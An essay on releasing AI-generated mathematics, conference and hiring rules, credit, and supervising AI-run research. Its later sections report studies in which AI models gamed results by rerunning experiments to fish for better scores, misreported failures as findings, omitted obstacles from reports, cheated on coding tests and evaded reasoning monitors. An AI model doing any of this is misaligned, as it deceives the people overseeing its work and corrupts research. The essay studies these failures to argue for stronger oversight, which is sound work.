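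AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) followed on 29 September. AGMAI first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. The other recommendations are for companies that continue. A mathematician who fully understands a result should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. Results that nobody yet understands need additional rules.

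AGMAI drew on more than 600 survey replies and reports that a "clear plurality" of respondents, which may not be a majority, supported its recommendations. The survey also asked about a specific situation in which OpenAI had announced that it had many results without giving details.

On 6 October, a week after AGMAI published its recommendations, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. The table compares the two.

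| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Name the model and publish the prompts | The model had no public name. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. |
| Summarize the model's reasoning for each result | Summaries for 10 of 372 families of results |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | An average only, equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro |
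| Use a repository that no AI company controls, with lasting identifiers and a record of changes | A GitHub repository with protocols for revising and citing papers |
| Search the literature and cite whoever introduced each idea | Papers with references, though Frank Calegari and others found credit missing |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state what has been formalized | Lean code for about 45 per cent of the papers by 12 November, some of it for a lesser theorem |
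| Report how staff chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems tried; staff picked the results to publish |

OpenAI did best on reporting failures, which companies had rarely done before. But the recommendation still lets the company decide which unsolved problems were of comparable difficulty.

The largest gap is in the reasoning summaries, which cover less than 3 per cent of the families. Even a full set could leave out false starts, because the company or its model writes the summaries. AGMAI therefore also encourages companies to release the model's first, unedited output. Readers could use it to see where the argument was difficult. Tao worries that smooth AI-written explanations hide this.

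OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen within days, so anyone who builds on a lemma needs to know which version they read and whether it has changed. GitHub keeps a history of changes, but a repository's owner can rewrite that history or delete the repository. arXiv keeps old versions available even after an author withdraws a paper, so it comes closer to what AGMAI wants.

AGMAI says a company should credit the paper that first introduced an idea, even if the company's model found the idea independently. That way, no one has to determine whether the model learned the idea in training, which outsiders usually can't do. The rule can't help a researcher whose draft was never public.

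For formal proofs, AGMAI asks for a challenge file that works with comparator, and suggests data linking each printed theorem to its Lean version. Those links would have shown readers which files covered only a corollary, which they instead learned from Kevin Buzzard's count. AGMAI accepts that formalization may take too long, in which case the company should state clearly what remains unchecked.

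A week was little time to meet all these requests, and AGMAI also wanted significant results released as soon as possible. But OpenAI chose the date, and AGMAI points out that language models make it easy to search the literature and improve a manuscript. OpenAI could also have provided a reasoning summary for every family.

The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejected the release altogether. According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the association called publishing more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power, not scholarship. It also accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's main request, to stop using internal models for this work. That accusation is fair, but OpenAI did follow some of AGMAI's other guidelines, which were written for companies that would not stop.

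AGMAI also wants companies to pay for the work of understanding their results, but to let existing non-profit institutions decide who gets the money. *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026) gives grants and conferences as examples, and describes a further call for fair access to the technology so that science does not split into ranks. OpenAI's promise to fund workshops meets the funding request only if people outside OpenAI choose the topics and speakers.

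Nobody can force a company to comply. One reader of *A Modest Proposal* argues that mathematicians have no leverage, because even a complete academic boycott would reduce the companies' income only modestly. Another replies that the companies sell a tool for research and invention, and that customers will stay away if they expect the seller to compete with them. The second argument is reasonable, but this pressure works only if customers outside mathematics share the concern.

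### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind released theirs

Anthropic released the Riemann hypothesis proof as a single result with complete Lean code but no full written argument, which was close to the reverse of OpenAI's release.

Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. At 50 lines a page, the proof shrank from about 348,000 pages to about 1,500. A specialist could conceivably read the shorter version, although short Lean code can be as hard to follow as long code.

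Google DeepMind published the written proof of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture but had not posted the Lean code by 5 December. Its May report on the Erdős problems gave how many problems its agent had tried and how many it had solved, four months before AGMAI asked companies for such figures.

Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* notes that Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish the methods behind its earlier system AlphaProof in a journal.

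### STOC 2027

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, a field where conference papers count for as much as journal articles do in mathematics. The 2025 and 2026 editions each received about 800 submissions. The organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, partly because submissions to a related conference, ITCS, had just risen 66 per cent from the year before. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions for 2027.

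STOC's 99-member programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. It worries about a flood of mediocre papers and about speakers who can't answer basic questions on their own work. The committee adopted several new rules as experiments.

Each author may appear on at most five submissions. This rewards people for choosing their best work, but somebody with ten papers can leave their name off five and let a colleague submit those. The limit also doesn't stop a hundred newcomers from submitting one AI-written paper each. Submissions doubled despite the limit, but they might have risen further without it, so we can't tell from the total whether the rule worked.

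Authors are no longer anonymous, and the organizers post every submission publicly. Authors therefore have a reason to submit finished papers that they are willing to defend, and referees can put a paper into a language model without breaking confidentiality. But referees now know when a paper comes from somebody famous. Public posting also gives every submitter a dated claim to a result, even if the committee later rejects the paper. Someone may submit work that has little chance of acceptance just to get that claim.

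Authors must also send a video explaining their paper. It should last 20 to 30 minutes and does not have to be polished, according to STOC's call for papers. Only the committee and the paper's referees can see the video, and they will use it particularly when they suspect that the authors don't understand an AI-generated paper. At 25 minutes each, 1,665 videos would take about 694 hours to watch, or seven hours for each committee member if one person watches each video.

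The video favors authors who can explain their work, much like Tao's rule that they should be able to give a clear talk on it. But an author can read a script that a model wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why a lemma is true. A short live conversation about a suspicious paper would be a better test, though it would take more time to organize.

Authors and referees may use language models if they disclose it, but every listed author must be human. The committee suggests that all papers include a paragraph on AI methodology, even if the authors used no AI. If every paper has one, honest authors have less reason to fear that disclosing AI use will count against their paper.

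### Hiring

Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist and former department chair, expects job candidates to word their AI disclosures carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once committees use the disclosures to judge them.

In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) also finds problems with the other evidence. Papers in the field list authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what. Recommendation letters were always flattering, and many now seem to be AI-generated. Committees may end up rewarding candidates for good prompting or access to expensive models. They also tend to count papers, as they did before AI.

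A group of theory faculty has proposed two changes to hiring, which Fortnow quotes and supports. Hiring committees would consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three from then on, which the candidate would choose. Committees would also test the candidate's understanding of those works more thoroughly, for example through a chalk talk, in which the candidate explains the mathematics at a blackboard and answers questions.

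Under this limit, a fourth new paper would not help anybody get a job, so candidates could spend the time improving the other three. They could still combine several results into one long paper, since a "work" has no fixed size. The cut-off date also favours people who were already publishing. A postdoc with twelve older papers could present fifteen works, while somebody who started publishing that autumn could present only three. Committees would have to allow for this or move the date forward as the years pass.

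The chalk talk is much harder to game, because the committee can ask questions the candidate hasn't prepared for. A candidate could study an AI-written proof until they could answer any question about it, but they would then understand the proof, and that understanding is much of what the committee wants to check. The talk would not show whether they could have found the proof themselves or can choose a good problem. Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could also test understanding, though he suspects departments would feel uneasy about leaving this to a machine.

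People without permanent jobs have the most at stake in these rules. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that hiring and funding may start to reward the use of AI for its own sake. That would disadvantage researchers who have no access to the best models or are unwilling to use them. A limit of three works eases this problem, because a candidate with an expensive model can't win on the number of papers alone. However, the model may still make those three papers stronger.

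### Who should get the credit

The Leiden group and STOC allow only human authors. The best argument for this rule is that a model can't be held accountable. It can answer questions about a proof, but it has no reputation or job to lose if its answers are wrong. When a model solves a problem from a one-sentence prompt, however, the rule either gives too much credit to the person who typed the prompt or leaves the theorem without an author.

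Credit could also go to the company. Eric Weisstein's reference entry, for example, credits OpenAI with disproving Connes's conjecture. Crediting the company correctly identifies who built and ran the model, and a company can keep records and correct errors after the employees involved have left. But crediting only companies would largely reward computing power, and the people whose ideas the model used could go unrecognized.

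A third option is to credit the person who directed the model. This is reasonable when the direction mattered, as Alpöge says it did when he steered Claude towards a promising approach to the Riemann hypothesis. One reader of *A Modest Proposal* argues that a human insight deserves recognition as the origin of the discovery if the proof depended on it and the model could not have reached it.

It is hard to tell how much the direction mattered, because the people who know may have reasons to slant their accounts. Job candidates benefit from understating the model's part, and companies benefit from understating the human's. Another reader of the post accuses OpenAI of withholding prompts so that it can present its models as working without human guidance. The reader offers no proof, but publishing the prompts, as AGMAI recommends, would largely settle the matter.

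Peter Woit suggests treating a result differently if someone obtained it just by telling an agent to "solve problem X". One way to do this would be to keep a separate record of machine results, as Tao's wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems already does on a small scale. An entry could list the theorem, the model, the prompt, the person who ran the model and the status of the Lean check, and later add the people who explained the proof.

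This seems the most promising arrangement because different people could receive different kinds of credit. The company would answer for corrections, and earlier authors would get their citations. A mathematician who made the proof readable would have a publication that a hiring committee could ask about.

The hard cases are papers that people and models wrote together, such as Tianle Liu's paper on Kac's walk. If the separate record carries less prestige, authors will be tempted to say that a model only assisted with work it led. An editor who doubted that claim would need to see the prompts, which often only the author and the AI company have.

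## Supervising research done by AI

Mathematics is probably the easiest field in which to supervise AI research, because a proof assistant can check every step of an argument. People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended claim and whether the result matters, and few are qualified to do so. Other fields have the same shortage of experts and no comparable tool to do part of the checking.

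### The capacity argument

Kallel and El Louadi describe the shortage by comparing two rates. Let B be the money available for generating results in some period, and g the cost of one certified claim, meaning a theorem whose proof the kernel has accepted. Let H be the hours that qualified experts can spare in that period, and a the hours one of them needs to audit a claim's formal statement. Then

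- claims arrive at a rate of up to B / g;
- experts audit them at a rate of up to H / a.

Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million each period producing claims at $2,000 each, which gives 500 claims. The field's experts can spare 200 days per period for audits, and each audit takes five days, so they can audit 40 claims. That is 8 per cent of the claims, and the other 460 join the backlog.

The $2,000 is Kallel and El Louadi's upper limit on the cost of one problem in OpenAI's August release. If $2,000 covered all ten problems, as OpenAI's public estimate suggested, the same budget would produce 5,000 claims. Neither figure counts failed attempts. OpenAI published about one family of results for every eleven problems it tried in October, and at that rate a claim costs eleven times as much as an attempt.

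The exact numbers matter less than how they change. Better and cheaper models lower *g*, but they don't produce more specialists in operator algebras, and Kallel and El Louadi see nothing that would bring *a* close to zero. When people wrote all the proofs, the numbers of new claims and qualified readers grew together, because the people making the claims were also the qualified readers. Now the number of claims can grow while the number of readers stays the same. A Lean certificate is still excellent evidence that a proof is valid, but it is becoming weaker evidence that any expert has looked at the statement.

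### Testing the assumptions

The time an audit takes varies by claim. It was short for the Riemann hypothesis but would be very long for the classification of finite simple groups, which requires thousands of lines of new definitions. A laboratory can therefore shorten audits by using standard definitions wherever they exist.

AI can also speed up auditing, for example by listing every condition in a theorem beside the sentence it came from. But to clear 500 claims in 200 days, experts would have to finish each audit in about three hours. If the price of generating a claim then halved and the number of claims doubled, they would have only about an hour and a half. The backlog will keep growing unless AI speeds up auditing as much as it speeds up production.

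You et al. argue against using AI to predict the score a human referee would give, because a predicted score adds no evidence. They want AI to act as a hostile auditor that runs the code, looks for a counterexample and reports findings a person can confirm. As a warning, they cite a 2024 trial of an AI assistant for the submission checklist at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors complied better with the checklist, but they could also fool the assistant with invented justifications.

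The supply of expert time is not completely fixed either. Kallel and El Louadi assume it is fixed only for the next few years, since more mathematicians are learning Lean. A laboratory could also spend part of its budget on audits. If an expert's day cost $1,000, an audited claim would cost $7,000, and the $1 million would pay for about 140 audited claims instead of 500 mostly unaudited ones. That would take 700 expert days, but the field in the example has only 200. Paying for audits therefore helps most in subjects with many specialists to hire.

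A sensible rule would be to audit a claim before anything important depends on it. A lemma that nobody uses can wait, but a result about the security of an encryption method needs an audit straight away. But AI agents may build on unaudited claims long before a person does, and one misread definition could then affect hundreds of later results.

Experts may also get involved late, as they did for some of the August results. But those results were on famous problems, and most of a laboratory's 500 claims would attract less interest.

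### Research without a kernel

You and colleagues offer a way to compare mathematics with other fields. They define the effective cost of checking a claim as

c / κ,

where c is the cost of the check and κ, a number between 0 and 1, is how decisive the resulting evidence is. A proof may take months to check, but then the matter is settled, so κ is close to 1. Suppose a computer simulation takes only two days to check but resembles the real world so loosely that κ is 0.05. Its effective cost is 40 days. A field with quick checks can therefore be harder to supervise than one with slow ones.

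The table shows roughly how the work divides in different fields.

| Field | What a machine can settle | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in Lean | Whether the proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the statement is right, and whether the result is new and matters |
| Verified software | Whether the code meets its specification | Whether the specification covers what users need |
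| Ordinary software | Whether the code passes its tests | What the tests leave out |
| Machine-learning research | The score of a particular run | Whether the comparison was fair and the explanation is right |
| Laboratory science | Calculations on the recorded data | Whether the experiment happened as described and measured the right thing |

In the empirical sciences, experiments serve the purpose that proofs serve in mathematics. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, remarks that nature is honest, in that it never tries to deceive the scientist. But a supervisor usually sees an agent's report of an experiment, which can still be wrong. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80 per cent of tasks. A referee who reads only the finished paper can easily miss such results.

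Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 British and American scientists in which 46 per cent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

### A test of inventing a training method

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from AI research. In October, Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, SDPO, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and no internet access.

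On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement over an existing method. It also slowed training, and at similar running times the figure fell to 15 per cent. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models reported better results than their methods justified. They repeated almost identical training runs, which made a high score by luck more likely. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so even a useless method can look like progress. The transcripts show that both models recognized this and repeated the runs anyway. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the existing work they drew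 on.

Newer models did better but had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without naming it in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper. The models evidently had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. The test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye note that models have improved very fast over the past year.

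### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, GPU credits and web access to write its own paper. The researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions.

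The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started in directions close to the authors' own, but dismissed those ideas after testing them on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up. They then presented the weak negative results as findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of the $3,000.

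The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample, although another run on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. Blind review would remove the bias but is unreliable in other ways. NeurIPS twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and the results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review.

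A broader test also supports this. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models, given 12 hours and access to powerful GPUs, fell short of the target on a set of 25 machine-learning research problems.

### Ordinary research work

Epoch AI has also given models the work its own staff do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the criteria on average, but that their work on every task would still have needed revision or rejection. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying, which would have misled anyone who read only the conclusion.

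The next round, in November, included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to decide when its work is finished.

Agents that fail at whole projects can still be very useful to researchers who direct them. Epoch AI now uses AI for one kind of chart that Fable 5.1 usually gets right the first time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that AI makes AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, as thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. If that is right, supervisors already have much more work to check than they would without AI.

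### What supervisors can do

The system that produces a result should not also decide whether it is good enough. In mathematics, a model can write a proof and a proof assistant's kernel can check it. Elsewhere, the checker is often another copy of the same model. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own output than less capable ones, and could be more biased.

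Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to get reviews from a subagent and from outside AI tools. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the AI reviews found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. But the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redoing the research. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents also relied too much on the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. A separate checker achieves little if the producer can choose which objections to act on, so a supervisor needs the power to stop or restart the work.

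Supervisors should also fix the claim, the measure of success and the number of runs before the work starts. For a theorem, a formal statement that somebody else wrote in advance settles most of this. Epoch AI fixed the measure and the method to beat, but the models could still run the same experiment many times. David Africa, who graded one of the agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues, similarly said that its results seemed to come from choices the agent had made afterwards.

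*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five autonomous research runs in which the researchers fixed more of the procedure, settling the review prompt, output format and scripts before sending anything for review. They later added a run whose result they had already seen, and ended the series one run early. They reported this as a deviation from the plan, which hadn't prevented the change but gave them something to measure it against.

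When there are too many results to audit, supervisors can pick some at random for a thorough check. In the example with 500 claims, suppose that 5 per cent are wrong. A random sample of 40 would contain at least one wrong claim with a probability of about

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87 per cent.

The audit has a good chance of showing that the batch has a problem, but each wrong claim still has a 92 per cent chance of being missed. A failed audit should therefore lead to a check of the whole batch; otherwise a laboratory loses little by submitting careless work. If all 40 sampled claims pass, the error rate could still be as high as 7 per cent, because at that rate a sample of 40 would contain no errors about one time in twenty.

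Gusev and Bernal Neira checked part of their agents' output and found no problems. This is encouraging, but it supports a conclusion about the rest only if they chose that part at random. Kallel and El Louadi suggest labelling each claim with the checking it has received, from the kernel alone up to a published argument that the formal and informal statements match. These labels would at least help readers tell audited claims from unaudited ones.

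Reading complete logs has the clearest record of success. Epoch AI learned from transcripts that its models had information about what the reruns would do, and Kirgis and colleagues used the logs to see when agents had abandoned promising ideas. But the team spent over a hundred hours on the logs from a handful of runs, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Nobody could read the logs of 10,000 agents this way. AI can search them for suspicious passages, but a person then has to confirm what it finds.

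A model's summary can't replace a log of its work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on these two models, which were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading programs that monitor its written reasoning. Logs should therefore include the commands, files and results of every run, so that a supervisor can check the work without relying on the model's explanation.

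Rewarding corrections has the least evidence behind it. None of the trials by Epoch AI or by Kirgis and colleagues tested whether a reward would make an agent admit that its result had failed. The closest example is First Proof's third batch, which deducted marks for wrong answers. Anthropic's system declined half the problems in that batch. Kallel and El Louadi propose a named and credited role, paid where possible, for the person who certifies that a formal statement matches the claim. Journals could extend this to anyone who finds a serious error, since a researcher usually gains more from a new paper than from correcting an old one.

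### What carries over to software

Proof assistants can also check software. A programmer writes a specification, which is a formal description of what the program must do, and then proves that the code meets it. Kallel and El Louadi say their argument applies exactly to this case, because the proof can't show that the specification describes what people want.

If the specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it, and the proof assistant will accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Even a better specification may leave something out. For example, a proof that encryption software gives the right answers doesn't rule out an attacker working out the key by measuring how long the software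 takes to run.

The same remedies also apply to research done by AI. Someone other than the AI should write the specification, an independent checker should confirm the proof, and a named expert should review what the specification leaves out. Kallel and El Louadi would send any claim about the security of a cryptographic method to expert review, even one with a Lean proof.

Most software has no formal specification, only tests, and a program can pass those without doing its job. METR (2026) encountered this problem when it estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, but over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure a reliable measure of the model's ability.

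Newer models cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1 per cent of the time. Several other companies' models cheated more than 10 per cent of the time. Small rates still add up over a long project. A model with a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating at each of 100 independent opportunities would cheat at least once 55 per cent of the time.

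### Where the comparison with mathematics fails

The most important difference is that a proof is valid however many attempts came before it. If a model writes a thousand faulty proofs and Lean's kernel accepts the next one, a reader can judge that proof without knowing about the failures. But if a model runs a thousand experiments and reports the best, the result may be pure chance, and it means little without a record of the others. Logs and plans are therefore much more important outside mathematics.

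Failure also means different things in mathematics and in experiments. A failed search for a proof doesn't refute a statement, and Lean accepts a refutation only if it has its own proof. An experiment that finds no effect may mean that the effect doesn't exist or that the experiment was too small to detect it. Deciding which takes judgement, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did badly at this.

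Repeating a check takes much less time and computation in mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. Repeating a full entry in Epoch AI's test, by contrast, could take up to 3,000 GPU-hours, and a clinical or biological experiment may take years.

A false theorem usually does little damage until somebody relies on it, but an AI system that controls laboratory equipment can act on a false conclusion immediately. King warns about connecting automated reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions, and asks for complete records of how a system reached each result and for people who are accountable for it. In such work, a supervisor has to check the plan before the experiment begins, because an audit of the finished paper would come too late to prevent harm.
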